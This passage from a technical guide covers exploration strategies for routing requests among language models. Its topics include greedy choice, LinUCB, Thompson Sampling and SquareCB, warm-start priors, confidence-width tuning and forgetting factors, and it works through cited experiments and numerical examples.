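The term 1{xᵀu ≥ 0} is 1 when xᵀu ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. With two models, let u be the difference between their estimated weights, θ̂₁ − θ̂₂. A greedy router calls model 1 when xᵀu is positive. The condition therefore means that, however wrong the current estimates are, each model keeps receiving prompts that vary in every direction of the feature space. Both models' estimated weights then converge to their true values. Features that follow a bell curve centred on zero satisfy the condition, as do independent features that equal 1 or −1 with equal probability.

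For two models with linear rewards, the regret of greedy choice then grows only with ln T, the best possible rate. The proof also assumes that prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the two models are nearly tied on few of them. The bound is too loose to be useful. With unit-length prompts spread evenly over 26 directions and noise of 0.5, the multiplier on ln T exceeds 100 million.

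Greedy choice did much better in simulations than this bound suggests. Bastani and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with two arms and three features, and ran each for 10,000 rounds. With diverse contexts, greedy choice had lower regret than a UCB method, two versions of Thompson Sampling and a method with scheduled exploration. But when they added a constant feature, the average regret of greedy choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

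### How a greedy router gets stuck

A constant feature always breaks covariate diversity. If u is −1 for the constant and 0 for everything else, xᵀu is −1 on every prompt, so the matrix in the condition is zero. Most linear routers need a constant, because without one they can't represent a model's overall quality.

In the earlier two-feature example, each prompt has a constant and a feature that marks maths questions. Suppose the router first tries both models once on each kind of prompt, and the large model happens to give one poor answer.

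| Model | Maths: true reward | Maths: first result | Other: true reward | Other: first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Large | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Least squares fits these four results exactly, with weights (0.4, 0.4) for the small model and (0.3, 0.3) for the large one. Subtracting the small model's weights from the large model's gives u = (−0.1, −0.1), so xᵀu is −0.2 on maths and −0.1 on other prompts. The router therefore sends everything to the small model and loses 0.3 on every request that isn't maths. A run of bad answers from the small model could still make the router try the large one again, but this becomes less likely as the small model's average settles near 0.4.

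Removing the constant would not be a realistic fix. Under covariate diversity, no linear reward model can give one arm a strictly higher reward than another on every prompt. But in routing, a strong model may well have a higher reward on every prompt, and a fixed price penalty lowers a model's reward by the same amount each time.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give a more general explanation using the idea of a decoy. A decoy is an alternative set of true rewards that would make a wrong policy the best one and that matches everything the router observes while following that policy. In the example, the decoy is the case where the large model really does earn 0.3 on other prompts. When there are finitely many possible reward functions, they prove that greedy choice avoids regret proportional to T for all starting data exactly when no decoy exists.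 If a decoy exists, some starting data can trap the router forever with a probability that is positive but may be very small.

A greedy router that ignores context can get stuck on the worse model. Suppose model A passes 90% of requests and model B 80%, and the router starts with one answer from each. A fails and B passes with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. B's average then stays above zero while A's stays at zero, so the router never calls A again and passes about 100,000 fewer requests out of a million than if it always called A. With 100 starting answers from each model, A's average has only about a 0.2% chance of falling to B's true pass rate. A warm start can therefore replace much of the exploration the router would otherwise do while serving requests.

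Bastani and colleagues also designed a compromise called Greedy-First. It starts greedily and monitors the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's matrix Σxxᵀ. If any arm's value falls below λ₀t/4 after a trial period, that arm's contexts are not varied enough, and the algorithm switches to a method that explores. In the simulations with a constant feature, it switched in only 69 or 139 of the 1,000 runs, depending on how the researchers generated the arms' weights, and it had the lowest average regret.

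Greedy-First is less suited to a large pool of models. If any model is inferior on every prompt, the algorithm eventually switches to exploring, because no good rule keeps sending such a model a fixed share of traffic. The operator can drop the model instead. In a test on dosing the drug warfarin, greedy choice had the lowest regret over the patients available, even though it never gave the high dose, which was best for very few of them. A router might similarly do well for a while without ever discovering what a specialised model is good at.

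### The bake-off

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested greedy choice on a much larger scale. They turned 533 datasets into bandit problems: 525 with one correct label per example, five that allow several labels, and three with graded costs. Each label was an arm, and the algorithm learned only whether its chosen label was right. All the algorithms used linear models updated with small gradient steps.

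Greedy choice had four main competitors:

- RegCB, an optimistic method that includes LinUCB as a special case.
- Cover-NU, which trains several policies to disagree with one another and randomises among their choices.
- Bagging, the bootstrapped form of Thompson Sampling described earlier.
- ε-greedy, which picks an arm at random with probability ε.

The table shows the number of datasets on which greedy choice did significantly better, minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

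| Greedy against | Success = 1, failure = 0 | Success = 0, failure = −1 | First scale, all settings tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 |
| Bagging | +50 | +36 | −22 |
| ε-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 |

The first two columns cover 330 datasets that the researchers had not used to choose default settings, and only the learning rate varied. The last column covers 530 datasets and uses the best settings for each. Greedy choice does relatively worse there because it has fewer settings to tune than the other methods. An operator with live traffic can't try every setting on the same requests, so the first column is closer to practice. In that column, greedy choice nearly matches RegCB and easily beats ε-greedy.

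How the reward is encoded also matters. Predictions start at zero, which can stand for either failure or success. Bietti and colleagues found that greedy choice did significantly better on 136 datasets when zero meant failure, and on 42 when it meant success. They suggest that failure is a good initial guess because a new learner is usually wrong.

These results probably make greedy choice look safer than it is for routing. In classification, a wrong label usually earns nothing, so the algorithm soon lowers its estimate for that label and tries another. In routing, the second-best model often answers correctly too, so its estimate stays high and a greedy router tends to keep using it. Of the 525 single-label datasets, 404 have only two labels, though greedy choice still did about as well as RegCB on the 36 held-out datasets with at least ten labels. None of the datasets changed over time.

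### A cold start with ten models

In May 2026, Bao and colleagues compared exploration rules on ten language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-chat. The researchers work for Continuum AI, which sells OrcaRouter, but the results in this part of their report don't make the product look good. Each rule started without prior data and learned from 5,000 RouterBench prompts under bandit feedback. The researchers then scored the resulting routers on RouterArena's 8,400 queries.

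| Rule | Score | Share of the most-used model | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat | 70.31 | 100% | 1 |
| LinUCB, α = 1 | 69.81 ± 0.40 | 15.5% | 10 |
| LinTS, v = 0.3 | 70.00 ± 0.42 | 72.8% | about 2 |
| ε-greedy | 70.71 ± 0.25 | 20.0% | 10 |
| Forced rotation, then LinUCB | 70.74 ± 0.08 | 18.2% | 10 |
| Linear fit, full feedback | 73.54 | 26.0% | 10 |

Bao and colleagues' ε-greedy rule picks a random model with probability ε and otherwise follows LinUCB, including its exploration bonus, so it explores more than LinUCB. This may be why ε-greedy did well in their test but was the weakest of the three rules in Sridhar and colleagues' test, where it had no bonus. Bao and colleagues did not test a purely greedy rule.

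The ± figures are standard deviations over three random seeds, which is too few to rank the four bandit rules. LinTS and LinUCB differ by 0.19, with a standard error of 0.33. ε-greedy and forced rotation lead LinUCB by about 0.9, which is borderline significant at the 5% level with so few runs. Forced rotation is the only rule that clearly beats DeepSeek-chat across seeds, by 0.43. But the spread across seeds doesn't include luck in the choice of test questions. If forced rotation and DeepSeek-chat had different outcomes on a tenth of the questions, that luck alone would give a standard error of 0.35.

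Full feedback has a much larger advantage, scoring 2.8 points above the best bandit rule. This gap is somewhat overstated because the researchers fitted the full-feedback model to the test prompts. But the warm-started router described earlier did not train on those prompts and still beat the best bandit rule by 1.3 points, so prior data helped more than any choice of exploration rule.

Bao and colleagues don't explain why LinTS settled on about two models, but the settings may be the reason. For an untried model and a unit-length prompt with λ = 1, LinUCB adds a bonus of 1. LinTS instead adds a random number drawn with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that number exceeds 1 only about once in 2,300 draws. Once one model has a predicted reward of 0.7, LinTS has about a 1% chance per request of drawing a higher number for each untried model. The test therefore gave LinTS little randomness relative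 to LinUCB's bonus, and LinTS might have used more models with a larger v.

LinUCB had the opposite problem because it used 424 features. If a model's answers cover all directions in the feature space evenly, it takes three answers per feature to halve the model's initial exploration bonus. For ten models, that is 12,720 requests with 424 features, but only 780 with 26. Splitting 5,000 prompts evenly gives each model 500 answers, which would reduce the bonus to 68% of its initial value with 424 features and 22% with 26. Real prompts cover the directions less evenly, so the true bonus was probably smaller. Still, LinUCB's most-used model received only 15.5% of requests, not much more than the 10% it would get from an even split.

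Heavy use of one model doesn't always mean that a router explored too little. The version without prompt features, described earlier, sent every request to DeepSeek-chat although it had learned from every model's rewards. DeepSeek-chat had the best average, so exploration would only have sent requests to models with lower averages. A greedy router stuck on the wrong model can produce the same traffic pattern, so an operator can't diagnose too little exploration from usage shares alone.

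### SquareCB: exploring in proportion to the predicted gap

ε-greedy ignores what the router has learned when it explores, which is expensive if prices vary widely. Suppose a router normally sends all requests to Mistral in the three-model pool, at a cost of $530 per million requests. With ε = 5%, a third of the random choices go to Gemini, and the bill rises to about $763.

Foster and Rakhlin (2020) proposed SquareCB in *Beyond UCB*. It is less likely to explore models that look worse. NeuSquareCB, described earlier, is its version for neural networks, but SquareCB works with any regression method that can update after each answer. It chooses each model other than the predicted best with probability 1 / (K + γ · predicted gap), and assigns the remaining probability to the predicted best.

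If a model is truly behind by a gap of Δ, it receives less than 1/(γΔ) of requests and loses Δ on each, so exploring it costs less than 1/γ per request whatever the gap. This keeps the cost of exploration under control when the predictions are right. When they are wrong, SquareCB relies on the regression to correct them. Foster and Rakhlin showed that expected regret on each request is at most

2K/γ + (γ/4) · (expected squared prediction error).

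A larger γ reduces the first term but gives prediction errors more weight in the bound. With the best γ, total regret grows with √(KT · S), where S is the regression's total excess squared error. For linear rewards, S grows only with d ln(T/d). With three models, 26 features per model and a million requests, the full bound is about 215,000, compared with 720,000 for the LinUCB bound given earlier. SquareCB's bound also holds when prompts arrive in an unfavourable order, such as a long block of coding questions from one customer.

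SquareCB needs no uncertainty matrix, which makes it attractive when the number of features, d, is large. It can use a regression that updates in time proportional to d, while LinUCB's updates take time proportional to d². The regret bound for that version doesn't depend on d, but it grows with T^(3/4) instead of √T.

SquareCB also has a better guarantee when rewards are not quite linear. If the best linear fit is off by at most ε (not the exploration rate here), SquareCB's bound gains a term proportional to ε√K · T, while LinUCB's gains one that grows with ε√d · T. In routing, K is usually much smaller than d. For example, with K = 3 and d = 424, √K is 1.7 and √d is 20.6.

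However, SquareCB explores a lot when γ is set to the value its theory recommends. In the example with a million requests, that value is about 64. With accurate predictions, Llama would get 8% of requests, Mistral 28% and Gemini 64%. The total regret from exploration would be about 14,000, ten times the regret estimated earlier for UCB1 on this pool. UCB methods and Thompson Sampling can reduce exploration faster when one model is clearly ahead and rewards are linear. Raising γ makes SquareCB explore less, but weakens its regret bound.

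Levy and Mansour (2026) object in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* that both SquareCB's rule and deterministic UCB can change their choices abruptly when new data shift the regression. Their own algorithm adjusts its probabilities gradually and has an optimal regret bound. But for every request, it has to recompute the probabilities that all its past policies would have assigned to the models, so total computation over T requests grows with T². A million requests require about 500 billion policy evaluations.

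### Repeatable choices, ties and useful logs

The rules also differ in ways that don't appear in a regret bound.

| Rule | Identical requests before an update | Probability of each choice | Two models with equal predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Same model | 0 or 1 | Needs a tie-breaking rule |
| ε-greedy | Usually the same model | Known | Needs a tie-breaking rule |
| LinUCB | Same model | 0 or 1 | Picks the one with more uncertainty |
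| LinTS | May differ | Must be calculated | Equal chance for each |
| SquareCB | May differ | Known | One gets a larger share |

Repeatable choices make a service easier to debug and keep a user from getting a different style of answer each time. LinTS is least repeatable when its predictions for the models are close. If two predictions differ by 0.02 and each draw has a standard deviation of 0.02, two identical requests go to different models 36% of the time. An operator can reduce this switching by reusing the same random numbers throughout a conversation.

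A deterministic rule is guaranteed to choose the same model again only if the prompt's text is identical. The warm-started OrcaRouter had no exploration bonus and did not update during the test, yet it scored only 22.62 on RouterArena's measure of robustness to rewording. Random exploration cannot explain this result, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the nearly equal top scores described earlier.

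Exact ties matter most at the start, when every prediction is zero. If the program breaks ties by picking the first model in its list, that model gets an advantage unrelated to its quality, and it may receive the whole first batch when feedback is delayed. Bietti and colleagues found in early experiments that breaking ties at random always helped.

Known probabilities let an operator estimate how a different routing policy would have performed on past traffic. The simplest method is inverse propensity scoring. Suppose the old router called model aₜ with probability pₜ and received reward rₜ, and the new policy always picks one model for a given prompt. Its estimated average reward over n requests is

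(1/n) Σₜ rₜ · 1{the new policy also picks aₜ} / pₜ.

As in Exp3, dividing by pₜ corrects for requests that went to other models. The formula works only if the old router had some chance of making every choice the new policy would make. Logs from greedy choice and LinUCB do not meet this requirement, because both always call the model with the highest score. When Bietti and colleagues used each algorithm's logs to estimate the value of choosing at random, ε-greedy's logs gave much better estimates than logs from greedy choice, RegCB or Cover-NU.

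Small probabilities make the estimate noisy. With ε = 5% and three models, each of the two less favoured models has a 1.7% chance of being called, so each of their answers gets a weight of 60. An estimate of what always calling Llama would earn, based on 100,000 logged requests, then has a standard error of about 0.020. With SquareCB's 8% it would be about 0.008. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) notes that doubly robust estimation, which combines inverse propensity scoring with a direct prediction of the reward, can reduce this noise. It applies the weights only to the prediction errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.14, the standard error with ε-greedy logs falls from 0.020 to about 0.003.

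LinTS also produces usable logs if the operator records the probability of choosing each model. With more than two models, these probabilities have no simple formula, but the router can estimate them by repeating the draw a thousand times and counting how often each model scores highest. It has to do this when it serves the request, because the posterior changes with later answers.

The same probabilities can also improve the regression. A poorly fitting linear model tends to adapt to the prompts the router already sends to it, as in the earlier example with long maths questions. Weighting each answer by 1/pₜ makes the fit represent all traffic, provided every model always has some chance of being called. In the bake-off, ε-greedy learned better with this weighted regression than with doubly robust estimates, by a net margin of 155 datasets.

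## Setting the confidence width and the prior

An operator's settings can matter as much as the choice of exploration rule. In the cold-start test by Bao and colleagues, the four rules scored within a point of one another, while starting LinUCB from fitted weights raised its score by 2.3 points. LinUCB and LinTS share three settings: the confidence width (α or v), the ridge penalty λ, and the prior, which both methods centre on zero by default.

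### Bonus, draw and ridge penalty

Suppose a model's reward on prompt x is xᵀθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule then gives the weights a Gaussian posterior with mean A⁻¹b and covariance σ²A⁻¹. Here A and b are LinUCB's matrix and vector, with a ridge penalty of λ = σ²/τ². The posterior standard deviation of the predicted reward is

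σ√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

LinUCB multiplies √(xᵀA⁻¹x) by α, and LinTS multiplies it by v. The posterior standard deviation is σ√(xᵀA⁻¹x), so LinUCB's bonus equals α/σ posterior standard deviations. LinTS's draws are v/σ times as spread out as the posterior, so they come from the exact posterior only if v = σ. The table converts three settings from earlier sections into posterior standard deviations, for judge scores with σ = 0.14 and for pass/fail rewards with an 80% pass rate, where σ = 0.4.

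| Setting | Judge scores | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, α = 1 (Bao and colleagues) | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| LinTS, v = 0.3 (Bao and colleagues) | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| LinUCB, α = 0.01 (Taberner-Miller) | 0.07 | 0.025 |

The ridge penalty acts as a prior. Setting λ = 1 has the same effect as adding one past observation for each feature, with that feature set to 1, the others set to 0, and a reward of 0. This prior is pessimistic when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the operator subtracts 1 from every reward, 0 becomes the highest possible reward. The predicted reward for an untried model is then the maximum, so even a greedy router will tend to try every model.

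### The same α on different scales

If a judge grades answers from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every prediction and gap becomes 100 times larger. The bonus stays the same, because A does not depend on the rewards. An α of 1 on the 0 to 100 scale therefore explores as little as an α of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale.

The scale of the features matters mainly at the start. Multiplying every feature by s has the same effect on the bonus as dividing λ by s². With 25 unit-variance features plus a constant, a typical prompt vector has length √26, so an untried model gets a bonus of about 5.1α when λ = 1. If the program first rescales every vector to length 1, the bonus is α. After 1,000 answers spread evenly over all directions, the bonuses are nearly the same, 0.161α without rescaling and 0.159α with it.

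The theoretical width depends on the reward scale through its noise bound. *Accelerating Linear Bandits with Persistent Candidate Sets* (2026) uses a width of 1.08 for 16 features, with a noise bound of 0.05 and λ = 0.2. With a noise bound of 0.5, the same formula gives 6.8.

A router's bonus can also depend on more than α. Taberner-Miller's router increases a model's bonus by a factor of up to about 14 when the model hasn't been called for a while. With her usual prior and α = 0.01, the bonus on a typical prompt starts at about 0.0015 and can grow to 0.021, more than twice the gap between Mistral and Gemini. An operator who uses the same α in plain LinUCB will get much less exploration.

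### Narrower than the theory requires

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, treated the width α as a free setting. In their simulation with ten features, the algorithm could choose any point in a ball, and they ran each of six widths 48 times for 16,300 rounds. Regret was lowest at α = 5, about 40% lower than at the theoretical width of 20, even though the true weights lay outside the narrower ellipsoid in about three quarters of the rounds.

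They also proved that if the options form a smoothly curved set, regret grows only with √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for every fixed α above zero. On such a set, a small change in the estimated weights always shifts the choice a little, so the algorithm keeps gathering data in new directions.

A router instead picks from a short list of separate models, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't change its choice. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show how LinUCB can fail when the set of options has corners. In their example, the best option earns 0.5 and has a feature vector half as long as that of an option earning 0.25. The bonus is proportional to that length, so LinUCB tries the worse option first. With any α up to 3/16, in almost half of all runs it never picks the best option. The context in this example never changes. A real router sees varied prompts, which could lead it to try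 the best option, as they can with a greedy router.

In other systems, α has little effect on performance. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) uses LinUCB to choose among language models that work on a task together. Average accuracy stayed between 86.97% and 87.78% as α rose from 0.01 to 0.5, and was 86.86% with no exploration bonus. These figures come from a single run, and the margins of error on individual benchmarks exceed one percentage point, so they can't establish the paper's conclusion that some exploration helps.

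### A warm start as pseudo-observations

A warm start replaces the zero-centred prior with estimates from earlier data. Taberner-Miller collects LinUCB's usual sums for each model from an offline set of prompts. Call them A₀ and b₀, and the weights fitted to them θ₀. The operator chooses a prior strength n, the number of live answers that the offline data should count for. The router then starts from

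s = n / A₀[d, d],

A = s A₀ + λI,

b = s b₀ + λθ₀.

The last feature is a constant 1, so the entry A₀[d, d] counts the offline prompts. With 8,374 training prompts and n = 1,164, s is 0.14, so seven old answers count about as much as one new answer. The term λθ₀ stops the ridge penalty from pulling the weights towards zero, so A⁻¹b equals θ₀.

Scaling A₀ down weakens the prior without changing its shape, so the router's initial estimates are still more certain for kinds of prompt that were common in the offline data than for rare ones. For a model missing from the offline data, Taberner-Miller's router initially predicts the same reward on every prompt, with equal uncertainty in every direction.

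### A confident prior that is wrong

A context-free example shows how the prior's strength interacts with the bonus. In the three-model pool, the true mean rewards are 0.793 for Llama, 0.923 for Mistral and 0.932 for Gemini. Suppose the prior swaps Llama's and Gemini's means and counts as 1,000 observations per model.

Without a bonus, the router first calls Llama. After m calls, Llama's estimate is about

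(1,000 × 0.932 + 0.793m) / (1,000 + m),

which falls below Mistral's 0.923 when m reaches 70. The router then switches to Mistral, whose estimate is already right. Gemini's estimate stays at 0.793 and nothing corrects it, because the router never calls Gemini. The 70 Llama calls lose 9.7 in total compared with Gemini, and staying with Mistral loses another 9,000 per million requests.

LinUCB would add a bonus of α/√(1,000 + m) to each estimate. As Mistral receives more calls, its bonus shrinks and its score approaches 0.923. Gemini gets a trial only if its own bonus, α/√1,000, exceeds the remaining difference of 0.130. The table shows the same calculation for weaker priors.

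| Prior strength | Llama calls before Mistral leads, no bonus | α needed for Gemini to get a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 4.1 |

A wide bonus fixes the problem slowly and adds many calls to Llama. At strength 1,000 and α = 5, Gemini gets its first call after about 32,000 requests, and by then Llama has received about 1,440 calls instead of 70. The recovery then sustains itself, because each Gemini answer raises Gemini's estimate by more than it lowers its bonus.

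UCB1 would also call Gemini eventually, because its bonus grows with ln t. This would take about 65,000 requests if the prior counts as 1,000 calls per model. LinTS with v = 1 would call Gemini on about one request in 50,000 once Mistral's estimate had settled. If the operator doubts the prior, lowering its strength is cheaper than widening the bonus.

### How Taberner-Miller tuned the router

Taberner-Miller had to choose α, the prior strength n and a forgetting factor γ, a number slightly below one that shrinks the weight of old evidence with every request. To avoid a three-way search, she fixed H, the number of requests after which new evidence should weigh as much as the prior. This requires

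n = (γ^(−H) − 1) / (1 − γ).

With H = 500 and γ = 0.997, n is 1,164. The formula assumes every request produces evidence about the model. A model that receives a third of the traffic needs about 810 requests to reach the same point.

She then replayed 1,785 validation prompts with six values of α from 0.01 to 1 and seven values of γ, using 20 random seeds. She measured answer quality across a range of budgets when nothing changed, and average reward after Mistral's quality collapsed halfway through. She picked the combination beyond which a small gain on either measure would have meant a large loss on the other.

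With a warm start, the search selected α = 0.01. A separate search for a router without a prior selected 0.05, which makes sense because that router has more to learn. Halving or doubling H left the warm-started router's α at 0.01. But 0.01 was the lowest value tested, so the results don't show whether a smaller α, or no bonus at all, would have done as well.

The exact strength of a good prior mattered little. The procedure gave strengths of 431 for H = 250 and 68,298 for H = 1,000, with slightly different forgetting factors, but quality across budgets changed by less than 0.25%.

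### Warm start against cold start

Taberner-Miller compared the two tuned routers on the 1,824 test prompts over 20 seeds. The table shows their average cumulative regret, measured against the oracle's score.

| Budget per request | Warm start, α = 0.01 | Cold start, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 87.0 |
| $0.0019 | 83.6 | 114.0 |
| $0.00066 | 133.9 | 147.5 |
| $0.0003 | 161.2 | 213.3 |

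The difference at $0.00066 could be chance, but the other three are larger than chance would explain. Without a budget, much of the warm start's advantage came early. After 200 prompts, the cold-started router had a regret of 16.2, about the same as choosing at random (16.0), while the warm-started router had a regret of 6.2. Results also varied less across seeds with a warm start, with a standard deviation of 1.6 compared with 24.8 for a cold start.

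These figures don't isolate the effect of the prior, because α differs too. Some of the cold start's regret may come from its wider bonus, which a router without a prior needs. Testing all four combinations of prior and α would separate the two effects.

Measuring against the oracle also makes the remaining regret look larger than it is. Always calling Gemini would give a regret of about 57 on these prompts, only slightly worse than the warm-started router's 55.0. Without a budget, the prior may have helped mainly by steering the router, from the first request, toward the model that was best on average.

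### How wrong a prior can be

Taberner-Miller then tested the router with worse priors, using the same test prompts and no budget. One prior came only from GSM8K's school mathematics problems, on which the three models score almost equally. Another used all the training prompts but swapped Llama's and Gemini's rewards. The router kept α = 0.01 and γ = 0.997. The table shows median regret, which was 78.2 for the cold-started router.

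| Source of the prior | Strength 10 | Strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All training prompts | 65.2 | 55.5 |
| GSM8K only | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| Llama and Gemini swapped | 78.2 | 106.9 |

A prior from MMLU questions alone also helped, with a median regret of 58.3 at strength 1,000. A prior from a random sample of 1,680 training prompts had a median regret of 55.1, as good as the prior from the full set of more than 8,000. For an operator building a prior, it is therefore more important that the sample be representative than that it be large.

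Only the swapped prior did harm, and the harm grew with its strength. At strength 1,000, the cold-started router had lower regret in 17 of 20 seeds. Always calling Mistral would have given a regret of about 73, so a regret of 106.9 corresponds to calling Llama roughly 260 times and Mistral for everything else. The context-free example needed only 70 Llama calls. With 26 features, poor answers to one kind of prompt only partly correct the predictions for other kinds, which probably explains much of the difference.

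Taberner-Miller recommends a prior strength of 1,000 if the data is representative, 100 if traffic may have shifted, and 10 if the quality of the prior is unknown. These figures depend on the forgetting factor, which gradually erases any prior. Without forgetting, a strong wrong prior would last longer.

### A prior from human preferences

An operator without scored answers can start from public data on which answers people prefer. PILOT, the method in *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints*, builds a prior for LinUCB from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. It works in three steps:

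1. Train a linear projection of the prompt embedding, so that prompts on which users preferred the same model lie close together.
2. Learn a vector θₐ for each model that points in a similar direction to the prompts on which users preferred that model.
3. Start LinUCB with Aₐ = λₐI and bₐ = λₐθₐ, so that its first estimate is θₐ, and continue with ordinary updates from bandit feedback.

The prior strength λₐ is the inverse of the model's accuracy during preference training. For example, an accuracy of 65% gives λₐ ≈ 1.5, so the prior has only about as much weight as one or two answers in each direction. The rule gives a stronger prior to a model with lower accuracy, which seems backwards if accuracy measures how well the vector predicts preferences.

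The paper tested PILOT on RouterBench's eleven models. It set aside 1,000 prompts for tuning, let the routers learn on ten elevenths of the rest, and then measured their performance on the remaining eleventh with exploration switched off. All the routers used the same rule for staying within a budget.

| Budget | Preference data only | Plain LinUCB | PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
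| $1.50 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| $2 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| $3 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

PILOT gained 0.03 to 0.05 over plain LinUCB, even though a router trained on the preference data alone performed poorly. Preferences from open conversation may be a weak guide to which model will do well on exam questions and code. The starting weights may not account for all of the gain, because the projection that produces PILOT's features was also trained on the preference data.

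The advantage didn't appear on the 1,000 tuning prompts. For α of 1, 2, 5 and 10, PILOT's average reward was 0.641, 0.645, 0.610 and 0.600, and plain LinUCB's was 0.640, 0.649, 0.623 and 0.601. Both did best at α = 2. Raising α from 2 to 10 lowered PILOT's average reward by 0.045 and LinUCB's by 0.048, close to the largest gain from the prior in the table above.

The paper also proves that a prior lowers LinUCB's regret bound if θₐ is closer to the true weights than zero is. The distance between θₐ and the true weights then replaces S, the bound on the length of the weight vector, in the theoretical width. In the earlier case with 26 features and λ = 1, a perfect prior would reduce the width only from 7.3 to 6.3. Raising λ to 1,000, which gives the prior more weight, would reduce it to 1.9. But with that λ, the width grows by 3.2 if θₐ is 0.1 away from the true weights.

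### Tuning without a second live trial

Replay lets an operator compare values of α without live traffic, but ordinary logs record only the chosen model's reward. If an earlier router chose models uniformly at random, the test program can skip every request where the α being tested would have led to a different choice. This keeps about a third of the log when there are three models and about an eleventh when there are eleven.

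*Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits* (Sharma and Suggala, 2025) studies how to choose α using earlier problems of the same kind. For a router, these might be the traffic of previous customers. For a fixed set of rewards, changing α slightly usually leaves every choice the same, so total regret is constant between a finite number of breakpoints. The algorithm finds the breakpoints, tests one α in each interval between them, and picks the value with the lowest average regret over the earlier problems.

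The guarantee requires a lot of data. For UCB, the required number of earlier problems grows with K ln T / ε², where K is the number of models, T is the number of requests and ε is the acceptable loss per request. With three models, 10,000 requests and ε = 0.01, this is about 280,000 problems, ignoring constant factors. If the old data cover only one model per request, the method also requires new data. When there are few models, the paper suggests collecting it by calling every model T times on each problem. An operator can still use the procedure with data from a few past customers, but without the guarantee.

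Other algorithms adjust the width while serving requests. *Syndicated Bandits* (Ding, Hsieh and Liu, 2021) puts a second bandit algorithm on top of methods such as LinUCB and LinTS. The second algorithm's arms are possible values of α, and it learns which one brings the most reward. *Online Continuous Hyperparameter Optimization for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kang and Hsieh, 2023) searches a continuous range instead of a fixed list. Its top layer uses Thompson Sampling and restarts from time to time, because the best setting can change as the lower layer learns.

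This second layer also has to explore. Sharma and Suggala note that one well-known method of this type adds regret on the order of √(MT) when it chooses among M settings over T requests. With five settings and 10,000 requests, that is about 220, ignoring constant factors, which is more than twice UCB1's total regret of 103 in the earlier three-model calculation. They also prove that when rewards are Gaussian with unknown variance, no algorithm can match the best UCB width on every problem, even in the long run.

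Ding and colleagues argue for online tuning because bandit problems don't allow tuning offline, as do Kang and Hsieh. Routing is often an exception, because an operator can send a sample of old prompts to every model. At the three-model pool's prices, 1,680 prompts for a prior and another 1,785 for tuning would cost about $54, plus the cost of judging the answers. The two samples should be separate, because a prior looks more accurate on the prompts that produced it. Tuning on those prompts would favour too strong a prior and too small an α.

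The replay also has to include changes in the models. When Taberner-Miller tuned only for quality under constant conditions, the search selected γ = 1, which gives old observations the same weight as new ones.

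## When models, prices and requests change

The standard forms of UCB, LinUCB, Thompson Sampling and neural bandits give old rewards as much weight as recent ones. This is reasonable only while each model's expected reward on a given prompt stays the same. Providers update models without renaming them, prices change, new models are released, and users send new kinds of requests.

### How old evidence misleads a router

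In the three-model pool with Taberner-Miller's default price penalty, Mistral earns a reward of 0.823 per request, Llama 0.793 and Gemini 0.757. Suppose an update lowers Mistral's reward to 0.650 after it has answered 10,000 requests. Leaving bonuses aside, Mistral's average stays above Llama's for about 2,100 more answers, which loses 300 units of reward compared with choosing Llama. If the update came after 100,000 answers, the delay would be ten times as long.

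The router is even slower to notice that a neglected model has improved, because it has stopped calling that model:

- UCB1 eventually tries the model again, but only after a long delay.
- LinUCB with a fixed α may never try it again.
- Thompson Sampling has a narrow posterior by then. If the model passed 600 of 1,000 requests and the leader passes 80%, a draw would have to land 13 standard deviations above its mean to match the leader.
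- A neural bandit has the same trouble as LinUCB, and each retraining also fits the network to old results in the replay buffer.

A change in the mix of requests does less harm to a router that uses context. UCB averages each model's reward over all requests, so a rise in coding questions can change which model is best overall. LinUCB's weights remain correct if rewards are linear in the features, but otherwise the best linear fit changes with the mix.

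A router does not have to relearn anything when a price changes if it stores quality and cost separately. When the reward is q − ρc, LinUCB's vector b is the sum of qx minus ρ times the sum of cx. If the router keeps these two sums separate and does not clip rewards, it can rescale the cost sum and recover the weights it would have learned at the new price. A router that stores only the combined reward has to relearn the price from new answers.

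### Forgetting factors, sliding windows and resets

One repair is a forgetting factor, as in Taberner-Miller's router. At her value of γ = 0.997, an observation keeps

- 50% of its weight after 231 requests,
- 0.997³³³ ≈ 37% after 333 requests,
- 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5% after 1,000 requests.

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a model that answers every request never has more than about 333 observations' worth of evidence. In the example above, Mistral's average would fall below Llama's after 64 requests instead of 2,100, however long the router had been running.

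LinUCB can forget without storing any past prompts. If s requests have passed since model a's last update, the router sets

A ← γˢA + xxᵀ and b ← γˢb + rx.

Shrinking A and b by the same factor leaves the estimated weights A⁻¹b unchanged. Only the confidence in them falls.

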